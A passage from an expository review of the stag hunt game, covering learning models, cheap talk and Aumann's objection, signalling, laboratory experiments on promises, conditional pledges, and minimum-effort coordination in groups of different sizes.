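Izquierdo and colleagues report that if players sometimes take the wrong action, no pair locks in for good, and where they started no longer matters in the very long run. They also show that in a prisoner's dilemma, joint defection can withstand single mistakes better than joint cooperation does. The same reasoning applies to the hare-1 game with aspirations of 0.5. At joint stag, a player who hunts hare by mistake is satisfied with the result and his partner is disappointed, so both become less likely to hunt stag. At joint hare, a player who hunts stag by mistake gets nothing and has no reason to try again. But the damage at joint stag is slight. With a learning rate of 0.5, each player's chance of hunting stag falls from nearly 100 to 93 per cent, and the next joint stag hunt recovers half of the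 loss. If both players at joint hare hunt stag by mistake in the same round, each one's chance of hunting stag rises from almost 0 to 50 per cent.

### Learning slowly

*Inefficient Learning Leads to Efficient Coordination* (2026) studies players without aspirations. Taking an action makes it more likely if it has ever paid off, even when it earns nothing this time. An action that has never paid off stays as likely as before. Both players start with an even chance of each action. A player who took an action in round N raises its probability p by

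**α × (1 − p) × (total earned from that action so far) / (N × payoff from joint stag)**

where α (alpha) is the learning rate, at most 1. Players may also have an error rate μ (mu), the chance of doing the opposite of what they chose. Each setting had 1,000 simulated pairs, which played until their probabilities settled or for 100,000 rounds.

In the hare-1 game, where the payoff for stag is four times the payoff for hare, about half of the pairs with a learning rate of 1 and no errors ended up hunting stag. A quarter of all pairs did so from the first round. If both players happen to hunt stag, the formula raises both their probabilities of hunting stag to 100 per cent, and neither hunts hare again.

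The other pairs are less likely to learn to cooperate, because hunting hare early makes a player more likely to hunt it again. A player who hunts hare in round 1 has a 62.5 per cent probability of doing so in round 2, whatever his partner did, and two more hares raise this to 79 per cent. Hunting stag is rewarding only when both players do it, and two players with this history have about a 4 per cent chance of both doing it in the next round. A joint stag hunt also has less effect in later rounds, because the formula divides by the number of rounds. A first joint hunt in round 1 raises each player's probability of hunting stag to 100 per cent, but in round 4 it closes only a quarter of the gap.

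With a learning rate of 0.1, about 90 per cent of pairs ended up at stag. At this rate, hunting hare once lowers a player's chance of choosing stag only from 50 per cent to 49, so both players keep trying both actions for a while. While they choose at random, they hunt stag together in a quarter of rounds, so stag earns each player an average of 1 per round. Each player hunts hare in half the rounds, which earns an average of 0.5 per round. Both players therefore come to favour stag before either has given it up. Having one slow learner in a pair also helped.

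In the hare-3 game, very slow learners settle on hare, because random play still earns an average of 1 per round from stag but 1.5 from hare. Stag earns more than hare under random play only if a hare is worth less than 2, which is also when stag is risk-dominant. Slower learning under this rule therefore makes a pair more likely to reach the risk-dominant equilibrium, which in the hare-1 game is also the efficient one.

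In the simulations, fast learners reach stag half the time when it pays four times as much as hare. The paper gives a different explanation for this: random players hunt stag together one time in four, so stag should become worthwhile when it pays four times as much. But this calculation counts hunting stag alone in the first round as a loss, whereas the update rule leaves the player's probability unchanged in that case. With that corrected, the first round favours stag on average as soon as it pays more than twice as much as hare. The 50 per cent result therefore doesn't follow from the one-in-four chance.

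Errors also helped fast learners, most of all at error rates between 0.2 and 0.3, because players who had begun to settle on hare kept choosing stag by mistake. When both players had a learning rate of 0.1, they had a high chance of learning stag at any error rate up to about 0.5.

These figures describe the choices players have learned to make, excluding the errors they continue to make. Two players who have learned to choose stag but err 30 per cent of the time hunt it together in only 49 per cent of rounds. In the hare-1 game they earn 2.26 on average, less than the 2.5 that error-free fast learners earn when half the pairs end up at each equilibrium. At an error rate of 20 per cent they earn 2.76. Errors would be more useful if players made them early on and then stopped.

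Players with a learning rate of 1 and no errors don't seem rational, though the paper describes them as perfectly rational. That description makes its result look as if bad reasoning helps. These players don't know the game, yet a joint hunt in the first round convinces them to hunt stag forever, and a hare in the first round turns them against hunting stag, which they have never tried. They also compare the total they have earned from each action, so an action can look better just because they have used it more. A rational player who didn't know the payoffs would try both actions several times before settling, as the slow learners do. The simulations show that players do better when they don't settle too early.

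Noisy learning may have advantages. In *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2026) let players' sensitivity to payoffs evolve along with their strategies. Sensitivity often kept increasing in prisoner's dilemmas, but in stag hunts it often stopped at a moderate level, or the population split into types with different sensitivities.

### Partners who can see each other

*Inefficient Learning Leads to Efficient Coordination* also reports an experiment in which 45 pairs of people played 5,186 rounds with the payoffs of the hare-1 game. Each player moved a mouse on a screen from a common starting point towards a reward 20 steps away at either end, and every step used energy. Nobody told the players what the rewards were or that getting one of them took both players. They couldn't talk, but they could see each other move.

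| Result | Rounds | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both went for the stag | 2,915 | 56% |
| Both went for the hare | 1,408 | 27% |
| One of each | 863 | 17% |

The paper presents this as agreeing with the model, in which pairs always end up coordinating and at least half of them finish at stag. But the 56 per cent is a share of all rounds, not of pairs, and it includes rounds in which people were still finding out what the rewards were. It could come from 25 of the 45 pairs always hunting stag and the rest never doing so, or from all 45 hunting stag a little more than half the time.

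A bigger problem is that the simulated players choose without seeing each other move. A person who sees the other mouse heading for the hare can turn round and lose only a few steps, so trying for the stag is much less risky than in the model. Overall, players went for the stag about 65 per cent of the time. If they had all chosen independently at that rate, 46 per cent of rounds would have been mismatches instead of the actual 17. Some of the difference must come from pairs that had learned to do the same thing, and some probably comes from watching, but the experiment can't separate the two. Players matched each other's direction after a third of a second on average. The paper interprets this speed as a sign of intuitive choice, but people following each other's movements might match just as quickly.

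According to the paper, seeing the partner move could affect decisions, and a future model should include this effect. *Computational joint action* addresses this by modeling a spatial stag hunt and examining how convergence on a joint strategy depends on what each player knows about the other. Hiding the partner in the mouse experiment would make it a fairer test of blind learning.

### Where learners start and what they fear

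A learner's prospects are much better if its partner already cooperates. *On Adaptive Emergence of Trust Behavior in the Game of Stag Hunt* (Fang, Kimbrough and colleagues, 2002) paired a simulated learner with partners who followed fixed rules. Each player received 5 if both hunted stag. A player who hunted hare received 3 if the other hunted stag and 1 if both hunted hare, while a player who hunted stag alone received nothing. The learner used *Q-learning*, which estimates the value of each action in each situation, counting both immediate and later rewards. In this study, the situation was both players' actions in the previous round.

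After 500 rounds, the learner always hunted stag with a partner who always did so, and always hunted hare with one who never hunted stag. It also learned to hunt stag with a tit-for-tat partner, who copies the learner's last move, even if that partner began with hare. This takes some foresight, because hunting stag after a round of joint hare lowers the learner's payoff by 1 in that round but raises it by up to 4 in every later round. With tit-for-tat, a learner who remembered four rounds reached steady cooperation after about 180 rounds, compared with almost 500 for one who remembered a single round.

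Those partners never learn, and tit-for-tat rewards cooperation by design. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* found that when both players learn, they can fail to reach the best outcome in a repeated stag hunt even if both use a fairness-minded learning rule. Joint hare is already fair, and neither player can raise the pair's total by switching alone. In the hare-1 game, a lone switch to stag lowers the total from 2 to 1.

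All these learners can hunt stag just by choosing to, but real hunters also have to find each other, pick the same animal and stay with it. Bernard, André and Bredeche (2016), in *To Cooperate or Not to Cooperate*, simulated robots that had to do this with wheels, sensors and a small neural network. The robots didn't learn during their lives, but those that caught more food had more offspring, which inherited the network with random changes. A hare was worth 50 and a jointly hunted stag 500 to each robot, so the critical share was only 10 per cent.

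Among populations that had first evolved to hunt hares, stag hunting appeared in only 1 of 30 runs, and stags made up less than 30 per cent of the catch in that run. When Bernard and colleagues replaced the network with a single gene for stag or hare, stag hunting took over in all 30 runs. Starting the robots with random networks, so that they had no habit of hunting hares, hardly helped. One run became clearly cooperative, and in two others half of the prey were stags.

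Risk explains only part of this. In another set of runs, a stag caught alone was worth as much as a hare, so the robots lost nothing by hunting stags. In 25 of 30 runs, they still hunted both animals alone. Pairing each robot with a copy of itself led to cooperation in 4 of 30 runs that started from hare hunting. The main obstacle seems to have been acquiring the skill of hunting together, which takes more than a single lucky change. A pair that learns by trial and error could face the same obstacle, because its first joint attempts may fail even when both have chosen stag.

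Attitudes to loss might also matter, since hunting stag alone feels worse to someone who hates losing. Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026), in *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, compared simulated learners who maximise their average payoff with loss-averse ones. The loss-averse learners judge each payoff against a reference point, and a shortfall weighs 2.25 times as much as an equal gain. Joint stag paid 3, hare paid 2 or 1 depending on the partner, and hunting stag alone paid nothing, which puts the critical share at exactly one half. After 50,000 rounds, players without any memory of earlier rounds had settled as follows:

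| Pair | Reference point: recent payoffs, own or partner's | Reference point: estimated value of the situation |
|---|---|---|
| Two loss-averse learners | Joint stag | Each hunts stag about half the time |
| One of each kind | Joint stag | Joint hare |
| Two average-payoff learners | Joint hare | Joint hare |

When players could remember two rounds, most pairs with a loss-averse member still learned to hunt stag, and two average-payoff learners each hunted stag about half the time.

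Loss aversion would be a surprising cause of stag hunting, and the study provides little evidence for it. It changed which action looked best in at most about 0.4 per cent of choices. The loss-averse learners also keep track of what their partner does and estimate the value of each combination of actions, while the others estimate only the value of their own actions. This difference could explain the results better than loss aversion does.

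Waldner and colleagues also included loss-averse players who know the payoffs. When paired with each other, these players always hunted stag. They use strong Stackelberg reasoning, choosing as though the partner could respond to their choice, which leads them to choose stag regardless of how loss-averse they are.

*Deterministic dynamics of distributional multi-agent reinforcement learning* varies the learners' outlook more directly. They estimate the whole range of results an action might bring, and they can be optimistic or pessimistic about that range. In a stag hunt where hunting stag alone brings a loss of 2, optimism improved coordination, as earlier studies had found.

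## Do talk and conditional promises help?

So far, the hunters have had no way to tell each other their plans. Suppose one of them can now promise, before they set out, to hunt stag. Economists call such a promise *cheap talk*, a message that has no direct effect on payoffs, binds no one and can't be checked. Farrell and Rabin (1996) point out in *Cheap Talk* that talk can still affect payoffs if people respond to it.

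Players can also ignore talk. If the listener pays no attention, the speaker might as well babble, and the listener is then right to pay no attention. This *babbling equilibrium* always exists, but Farrell and Rabin consider it absurd when two people share a language and neither has a reason to lie. In practice, people start from the usual meaning of the words, then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

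Researchers have suggested two tests of whether a promise is credible. A promise is *self-committing* if the speaker wants to keep it when they expect the listener to believe it. It is *self-signalling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. A promise to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma fails both tests. A promise to hunt stag is always self-committing, because stag is the best response to a partner who hunts stag, but it isn't always self-signalling.

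### Aumann's argument

Robert Aumann's objection to agreements, which persuaded Harsanyi to give up payoff dominance, comes from *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990). His example has these payoffs:

| Your choice | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 9 | 0 |
| Hare | 8 | 7 |

A player who has decided to hunt hare gets 8 if his partner hunts stag and 7 if his partner hunts hare. He therefore wants his partner to hunt stag, and he will promise to hunt stag if that helps. A player who means to hunt stag will make the same promise, so the listener learns nothing from it. The critical share in this game is 7/8, so a listener who, before the promise, put the chance of his partner hunting stag below 7/8 should still hunt hare after it.

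The argument loses its force in the running games, where a hare hunter gets 1 or 3 whatever his partner does. He gains nothing by lying or by telling the truth, and Crawford (1998), in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*, suggests that Aumann's logic may therefore extend to such games. But even a slight dislike of lying would keep him honest, whereas in Aumann's game the dislike would have to outweigh a gain of up to 1.

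Listeners can also tolerate some lying. Suppose a listener at first thinks the other player is equally likely to hunt stag or hare, every stag hunter promises stag, and a fraction m of hare hunters falsely promises it too. The chance that a promise is sincere is then 1/(1 + m). In the hare-1 game, that is always high enough to make stag the better choice. In the hare-3 game, stag is better only if fewer than a third of hare hunters lie, and in Aumann's game only if fewer than a seventh do.

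Joseph Farrell replied in 1988 that it matters whether a player chooses his message or his move first. If he has already decided to hunt hare, Aumann's argument is compelling. If he speaks first, he can still choose what to hunt in light of what his partner now expects. A speaker in Aumann's game who is sure that his partner believes him gets 9 by keeping his promise and only 8 by breaking it. But keeping it is better only if he is more than 7/8 sure, so the players need to trust each other's response to the promise, just as they had to trust each other to hunt stag before. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, concludes that both views are internally consistent and that the answer depends on people's beliefs.

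Charness also describes two later results about one-way messages. Hurkens found in 1996 that if sending a message can reduce the speaker's payoff even slightly, the speaker must get his preferred outcome. Charness suggests that discomfort about lying could act as this reduction. Andreas Blume found in 1998 that effective one-way talk can be stable if the speaker's preferred equilibrium is not risk-dominated. Blume's result applies to the hare-1 game but not the hare-3 game.

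### The secret handshake

Signals can also help players who don't think about whether to believe them. Robson (1989), in *Efficiency in Evolutionary Games*, imagined newcomers who give a costless signal, or "secret handshake". They hunt stag with partners who also give it and hare with everyone else.

Suppose a share e of a hare-3 population uses the handshake. These hunters earn 4 with each other and 3 with everyone else, so they average 3 + e, while ordinary hare hunters earn 3. The handshake removes the invasion barrier because its users never hunt stag alone. The same is true in Aumann's game, where they earn 7 + 2e and the hare hunters earn 7. The argument in *Efficiency in evolutionary games* applies to any game with several evolutionarily stable strategies that have different payoffs. The handshake destabilizes any of these strategies that has a lower payoff than another.

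The handshake works less well if hare hunters start to copy it. Let g be the share of the population that uses the handshake sincerely and i the share of impostors, who give the signal but always hunt hare. In the hare-3 game, sincere users earn

**4g + 3(1 − g − i)**

on average, because they get nothing from impostors. This is more than 3 only if g is greater than 3i. The critical share of 3/4 thus returns, but it now applies only to the people who give the signal. If 1 per cent of the population are impostors, the newcomers must make up more than 3 per cent.

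Impostors in the running games earn no more than other hare hunters, so selection doesn't favour copying the signal, though it could still spread among hare hunters by chance. In Aumann's game, an impostor gets 8 instead of 7 whenever he meets a sincere user, so copying does spread. Sincere users still spread faster than impostors as long as they make up more than 7/8 of those who signal. If everyone ends up hunting stag, an impostor earns 8 while the others earn 9, so impostors can't spread. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, impostors always earn more than sincere users, so cooperation based on the signal doesn't last.

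If impostors win, everyone gives the signal and hunts hare. Newcomers then need a different signal, one that hare hunters rarely use.

### Signals that begin without meaning

Robson's newcomers arrive with a signal and a rule for using it, whereas Skyrms simulated populations that start with neither. With two signals, A and B, each of the eight possible strategies specifies which signal to send and what to hunt after receiving each one. The population starts with a random mixture of these strategies and evolves by the replicator equation. He found that adding signals considerably enlarged the basin of attraction of stag hunting.

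Signals can do this because people who send the same one may happen to cooperate more with each other. Suppose half of a hare-3 population sends A and half sends B. Two A senders who meet each hunt stag 80 per cent of the time, but people in all other pairs do so only 40 per cent of the time. Overall, people hunt stag half the time, well below the critical share. Yet an A sender who always hunts stag with other A senders earns an average of 3.2 in those meetings, more than the 3 a hare is worth. Stag hunting therefore spreads among A senders while it declines in the other pairs. A senders then earn more than B senders, so signal A spreads too. Once everyone sends A and hunts stag, the signal no longer carries any information.

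Skyrms also found stable mixtures in which signals keep their meaning. For example, half the population may send A and half B. Everyone hunts stag when their partner sends the other signal and hare when their partner sends the same one. In the hare-3 game, everyone earns 3.5 on average, and no one can gain by changing their signal or response.

### Promises in the laboratory

Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross tested promises in *Communication in coordination games* (1992). In one of their games, hunting hare always earned a player 800 points, hunting stag together earned each player 1,000 and hunting stag alone earned nothing. The critical share was 80 per cent, slightly higher than in the hare-3 game. In the last 11 of 22 rounds, pairs hunted stag together 0 per cent of the time without messages, 53 per cent when one player could announce a choice and 90 per cent when both could.

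Crawford attributes the difference to reassurance. When only one player speaks, the listener hears a promise, but the speaker learns nothing about the listener. When both speak, each hears the other promise to hunt stag.

A hare hunter had no reason to lie in that game. *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) tested whether such a reason matters by comparing that game with one like Aumann's, in which a hare hunter did have a reason to lie, because hare paid 900 if the partner hunted stag and 700 if the partner hunted hare. At the University of Manchester, 160 people each played one of the two games for ten rounds, with a new partner each round. In half of the sessions, both players first announced their intentions through a computer.

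People promised stag about equally often in the two games, in 86 and 81 per cent of announcements. When hare paid a fixed amount, both players hunted stag in 137 of the 148 cases where both had promised to. When hare paid more if the other player hunted stag, they did so in only 32 of 130 such cases.

In the second game, messages raised joint stag hunting from 5.5 to 18.5 per cent, but they also raised mismatches, in which one player hunts stag alone, from 27 to 47 per cent. Because of these added mismatches, average earnings fell slightly, from about 649 points per round to 638. In the first game, average earnings rose from 684 to 886 with messages.

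Charness tested Farrell's point about timing on 252 people in Barcelona. They played ten rounds with partners drawn at random from groups of six, and only one player in each pair sent a written message. The main experiment used three versions of Aumann's game, with critical shares from 67 to 87.5 per cent. When the sender wrote the message before choosing a move, 95 per cent of messages promised stag, and senders kept 94 per cent of those promises. Pairs hunted stag together 86 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent without messages.

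In another treatment, senders had to choose their move first, and receivers knew this. Joint stag hunting fell to 38 per cent. Senders who had already chosen hare still promised stag in 63 of 95 cases, as Aumann would expect. Promises of stag were true 57 per cent of the time, far below the 86 per cent needed to make stag the receiver's better reply. Two of the six groups hunted stag almost all the time, two soon hunted almost only hare, and two remained mixed. With so few groups, the most cautious statistical test found no significant difference between this treatment and play without messages.

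Charness also ran versions of the two games from Manchester in which only one player sent a message, and did so before choosing a move. The table gives the share of pairs in each of the three studies that hunted stag together.

| Game and study | No messages | One-way | Two-way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hare pays a fixed amount: *Communication in coordination games* | 0% | 53% | 90% |
| Hare pays a fixed amount: Clark and colleagues | 2% | – | 70% |
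| Hare pays a fixed amount: Charness | – | 72% | – |
| Hare pays more beside a stag hunter: Clark and colleagues | 5.5% | – | 18.5% |
| Hare pays more beside a stag hunter, same payoffs: Charness | – | 84% | – |
| Hare pays more beside a stag hunter, three other versions: Charness | 16% | 86% | – |

Aumann was right that players who plan to hunt hare will often promise stag if they gain when their partner hunts it. In Charness's message-first games where hare paid more if the partner hunted stag, 32 of the 43 senders who went on to hunt hare had promised stag. Where hare paid a fixed amount, only 3 of 23 had. But he was wrong to expect that such promises would never work. So few senders in Barcelona planned to hunt hare that receivers did well to believe a promise, even in a game where senders could gain by lying.

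With identical payoffs, both players chose stag 18.5 per cent of the time in Manchester and 84 per cent in Barcelona, a difference that remains hard to explain. Charness suggests that simultaneous messages may be harder to interpret, that written promises may seem more credible than computer messages, or that students in the two cities expected different things of their partners. People don't simply feel bound by what they write. When Charness had players send the same kind of message in a prisoner's dilemma, 71 of 90 senders promised to cooperate and only 7 of them did.

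In Manchester, the game like Aumann's was also slightly riskier than the one with a fixed hare payoff, with a critical share of 87.5 per cent instead of 80. This difference probably doesn't explain the gap, because joint stag hunting in Barcelona hardly changed over a wider range of risk.

Even credible messages don't always lead people to hunt stag. Clark and colleagues tried a third game, in which hare paid 900 if the other player also hunted hare but only 700 if the other player hunted stag. This isn't a stag hunt in the usual sense, but it gave hare hunters a positive reason to be honest about their plans. Only about half of the announcements were for stag. Pairs who agreed on hare kept the agreement in 21 of 22 cases, so people used credible messages to settle on the worse equilibrium, which paid almost as much as the better one.

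People can also judge a partner by past behaviour. An experiment in *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* let players either exchange messages or see what their opponent had done in the previous round. Players cooperated more with either kind of information than with none, and which kind worked better depended on the game.

### Promises that bind only if enough people make them

A hunter might be willing to promise to hunt stag if enough others do the same. Avramopoulos (2016), in *Jump-starting coordination in a stag hunt*, studies voluntary arrangements of this kind, which add options to the game but leave the original payoffs alone. His main example is the internet, which is made up of about 50,000 independently run networks. A more secure way of routing traffic costs the first networks to adopt it money and gives them little protection until many others join them.

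In one of his proposals, players can vote to cooperate, and their votes become binding only if everybody votes. Anyone who then fails to cooperate receives a penalty at least as large as the cost of cooperating.

A similar pledge could work with fewer than all the players. Suppose 100 hunters in the hare-3 game meet in random pairs, and a pledge to hunt stag becomes binding once 76 of them sign it. A signer who breaks a binding pledge pays a fine of more than 3. Each hunter can then reason as follows:

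1. If fewer than 75 others sign, my signature has no effect. I hunt hare and get 3, as before.
2. If exactly 75 others sign, my signature makes the pledge binding. At least 75 of my 99 possible partners will hunt stag, so I earn at least 3.03 on average.
3. If 76 or more others sign, the pledge binds them without me. Stag now pays me at least 3.07, so I want to hunt it whether I sign or not.

Signing therefore never makes a hunter worse off and sometimes makes him better off. Once the pledge binds, the hunters who didn't sign also do better by hunting stag, and everyone ends up with 4. The fine removes the fear that other signers will back out. A signer who hunts hare is left with less than nothing, which is worse than hunting stag alone, so no signer has a reason to break the pledge and nobody pays the fine.

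This doesn't remove the bad equilibrium altogether. If no one signs, one signature changes nothing, so no one has a positive reason to go first. But a hunter loses nothing by signing, so hunters can drift towards signing one at a time. Once everyone hunts stag, nobody gains by going back. Avramopoulos bases much of his case for the vote on this kind of drift.

Requiring unanimity is riskier in a large group. If each of 50,000 networks had a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing to vote by mistake, the vote would succeed less than 1 per cent of the time. Avramopoulos recognises this problem and suggests that a large enough majority could suffice, since the remaining players would then want to follow. But if people who don't cooperate also get a share of the catch, a lower threshold gives them a reason to leave the voting to others.

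Avramopoulos compares the vote to Kickstarter, a website that collects pledges for creative projects and charges contributors only if a project reaches its target. He isn't sure that contributors face a stag hunt, but they too can pledge money without risking it on a project that attracts too little support.

His other proposal is insurance. Suppose a hunter whose hare is worth 3 can pay 0.05 for a policy that gives him 3.1 if he hunts stag and his partner doesn't. He then gets 3.95 if the hunt succeeds and 3.05 if it fails, both more than a hare is worth, so no rational player will hunt hare. But if everyone can work that out, they can all expect their partners to hunt stag, and no one needs to buy the policy. Avramopoulos (2018) similarly argues in *On incremental deployability* that the possibility of committing to a promise can bring about a good outcome even if nobody commits.

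These arrangements require outside help that cheap talk doesn't. Someone must enforce commitments, measure how much each player gives up to cooperate, and check afterwards who cooperated. An insurer also needs enough money to make its offer believable. Avramopoulos suggests that contract law could enforce commitments between networks, or that service providers could jointly slow the traffic of those who break them. The second option requires the providers to cooperate in punishing, which may leave them worse off. In either case, the enforcers would have a smaller role than Hume's magistrates, since they would enforce only the promises that people choose to make.

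Two hunters may not need conditional promises. In the Manchester game with a fixed hare payoff, players hunted stag 96 per cent of the time after both had promised to, which would be more than enough for the hare-3 game. But if a hunt needs ten people, each as reliable as those players, the chance that all nine of a hunter's partners keep their word is only about 71 per cent. He needs 75 per cent, so he would do better to hunt hare.

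## What do people and other animals do?

People who can't exchange promises have to guess what the others will do, and a good outcome becomes less likely as the group grows. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil showed this in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990) using the *minimum-effort game*, a stag hunt with seven actions instead of two. Each player chooses an effort level from 1 to 7 without seeing the others' choices, and everyone's payoff depends on the lowest choice in the group.

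### Large groups and pairs

Weber, in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (2006), used the same game with every payoff 40 cents lower, which leaves the incentives unchanged. His payoffs in dollars follow the formula

**0.20 + 0.20 × lowest choice in the group − 0.10 × own choice**

Each player gets 90 cents if everyone chooses 7 and 30 cents if everyone chooses 1. A player who chooses 7 while someone else chooses 1 loses 30 cents. The game has seven equilibria in which everyone chooses the same level, and the higher that level, the more everyone earns.

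Van Huyck and colleagues ran the game with seven groups of 14 to 16 people. After the third round, the lowest choice was 1 in every group. Pairs who stayed together did much better, and 12 of 14 reached an effort of 7. Weber combined these results with those of later experiments:

| People in the group | Number of groups | Lowest choice was 7 in round 5 | Lowest choice was 1 in round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
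| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 or 9 | 7 | 0% | 100% |
| 14 to 16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

The critical share rises with group size here for the same reason as in any hunt that needs everybody. Suppose players choose only between 7 and 1. In a pair, 7 is the better choice if the partner is more than 50 per cent likely to choose it. In a group of 15, all 14 others have to choose 7 for it to be the better choice, so each of them must be more than about 95 per cent likely to do so.

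Large groups also do worse even when their members are just as trusting. If each person has an 80 per cent chance of choosing 7, both members of a pair choose it 64 per cent of the time, but all members of a group of 15 do so less than 4 per cent of the time. Those who chose 7 then see a low minimum and reduce their effort.

*An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) explains the results as adaptation by players who are unsure of each other, and finds that the results correspond closely to predictions based on Maynard Smith's evolutionary theory. Selection could lower effort through the payoffs. If everyone in a group chooses effort 7 and one member switches to 6, his payoff falls from 90 cents to 80, but everyone else's falls to 70. He earns less than before but more than anyone else in the group, so imitators will copy him.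 Weber noticed that effort often dropped in the last rounds of these experiments and suggested that some players may have been trying to do better than the others.

In *Essays on Cooperation and Coordination*, Romero (2010) found evidence of *hysteresis* in the minimum-effort game, meaning that people's choices depended on the game's earlier payoffs as well as its current ones. Quantal response equilibrium can produce this effect when it has more than one solution, because players may stay near the solution they started from as the payoffs change. Romero and Noah Myung also found that making effort more expensive can raise average payoffs, although it makes high effort riskier.

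### Starting small

Large firms and communities manage to coordinate, and Weber thought this might be because most of them started small. Each session of his experiment had 12 students. In five control sessions, all 12 played from the beginning, and the lowest choice fell to 1 every time.

In another 12 sessions, only two people played at first. The rest joined later, almost always one at a time, on a schedule that everyone knew in advance. In nine of these sessions, newcomers knew the lowest choice from every earlier round, and everyone knew this. In the other three, newcomers waited in another room and learned nothing about earlier rounds.

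The pairs coordinated well, and all but one reached 7 and stayed there for at least two rounds before anyone joined. What happened next depended on what the newcomers knew:

- Among the nine groups with informed newcomers, three were still at 7 when they reached 12 people. Another three had reached levels of 3, 4 and 5, and the last three had fallen to 1.
- All three groups with uninformed newcomers had fallen to 1 by the time they had eight people. In each of them, at least six of the ten newcomers chose less than 7 in their first round.

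The evidence for growth is weaker than these outcomes suggest, because players in the same session influence each other. When Weber treated each session as a single observation, the difference between groups with informed newcomers and the control groups was only marginally significant. Still, three groups of 12 reached 7, which none of the larger groups in the earlier experiments had done.

Even slow growth was risky. The lowest choice fell 34 times in these sessions, and 24 of those drops came when a group had just grown. One group seemed to develop a convention of lowering effort by one level whenever somebody joined, and several members began lowering their choices in advance.

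In a follow-up experiment, Weber let one participant in each session decide when to add people. All four of these managers at first added people too quickly, and effort fell. Two of them started again more slowly and ended up with groups of 12 at effort levels 6 and 7.

Groups can also grow without a manager. *Efficient Large‐Size Coordination Via Voluntary Group Formation* describes an experiment in which players could leave their group, groups could merge, and larger groups could earn more. Most communities ended up with large groups at the efficient outcome. These grew from small groups whose members made the maximum effort and didn't overreact when somebody occasionally did less. People who had doubts at first eventually followed the same norm. This fits the models in which stag hunters find each other or move to a new valley.

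### How much is the hare worth?

Two-player experiments make it easier to see the effect of payoffs. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, combined the data from eight earlier experiments with 970 participants. Players changed partners and could not send messages. In some of these games, the payoff from hare did not depend on the partner, so they can be rescaled to match the running examples, with 4 for joint stag and 0 for hunting stag alone:

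| Value of a hare | Critical share | People | Chose stag in round 1 | Chose stag in round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.33 | 33% | 10 | 90% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 90 | 69% | 90% |
| 2.75 | 69% | 90 | 73% | 53% |
| 3 (the hare-3 game) | 75% | 110 | 60% | 56% |
| 3.2 | 80% | 80 | 41% | 13% |

None of the experiments used the hare-1 game exactly, but the first row is close to it.

In the hare-3 game, 60 per cent of people hunted stag in the first round. Level-k reasoning that starts from a random partner and the quantal response path that starts from pure noise both predict a lower share. Many people are evidently drawn to the payoff-dominant outcome before they have any experience.

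A rate of 60 per cent is still too low to make stag the better choice, so both imitators and best responders should have moved towards hare. The average hardly changed, but by round 8 nobody hunted stag in some hare-3 sessions and everybody did in others. Chance could explain part of this difference. If each person has a 60 per cent chance of starting with stag, about one in six groups of ten will have at least eight stag hunters in the first round, which is enough to make stag the better choice for everyone.

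Stag hunts with the same critical share can differ in how much players lose by choosing wrongly. *Optimization Incentives and Coordination Failure in Laboratory Stag Hunt Games* (Battalio, Samuelson and Van Huyck, 2001) compared three such games, each with a critical share of 80 per cent. In each game, 64 people played 75 rounds in groups of eight with random partners. The table shows results from Dal Bó and colleagues, with payoffs scaled so that joint stag is 1 and joint hare is 0. The first row also includes 64 people from a later experiment with equivalent payoffs.

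| Loss from leaving joint stag alone | Loss from leaving joint hare alone | Chose stag in round 1 | Chose stag in round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.36 | 75% | 71% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 70% | 55% |
| 2 | 8 | 53% | 31% |

People gave up stag faster when wrong choices cost more. Logit choice predicts this, because multiplying all the payoffs by a constant has the same effect as making players more precise, and precise players move faster towards the action that pays more. Battalio and his co-authors also found that larger costs made people more likely to choose the best response and more sensitive to what had happened in earlier rounds.

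The same numbers allow another interpretation. The table fixes the advantage of joint stag over joint hare at 1, so as the loss from a wrong choice grows, the advantage becomes smaller relative to that loss. In the third game, players who hunted stag risked eight times as much as they could gain by moving from joint hare to joint stag. Some players may have decided that cooperation wasn't worth the risk.

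### Sixteen games at once

The earlier experiments provide little evidence about games that favour stag, because only two of their 18 sets of payoffs made stag risk-dominant. In those two, 96 and 100 per cent of people hunted stag by round 8, compared with 0 to 90 per cent in the others. Dal Bó and colleagues found that when the critical share was 10 percentage points lower, the rate of stag hunting in round 8 was roughly 18 points higher. Once they controlled for the critical share, whether stag was risk-dominant made no significant difference.

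A new experiment at Brown University covered a wider range. Seventy students played 16 games in each of 15 rounds, with a new partner every round. Players always earned 90 points each if both chose stag and 60 each if both chose hare, while the payoffs for choosing differently varied. The computer picked one game from one round to determine each student's earnings, at $35 per 100 points. The table gives the share of students who chose stag in the last round, with the critical share in brackets.

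| Hare beside a stag hunter pays | Stag alone pays 40 | Stag alone pays 30 | Stag alone pays 20 | Stag alone pays 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 50% (80%) | 21% (86%) | 11% (89%) | 9% (91%) |
| 65 | 84% (44%) | 36% (55%) | 20% (62%) | 10% (67%) |
| 45 | 96% (31%) | 80% (40%) | 40% (47%) | 19% (53%) |
| 25 | 97% (24%) | 96% (32%) | 91% (38%) | 57% (43%) |

In the games in the bottom two rows, a hare hunter earns less when paired with a stag hunter than with another hare hunter. These games therefore aren't stag hunts in the usual sense, though they have the same two equilibria.

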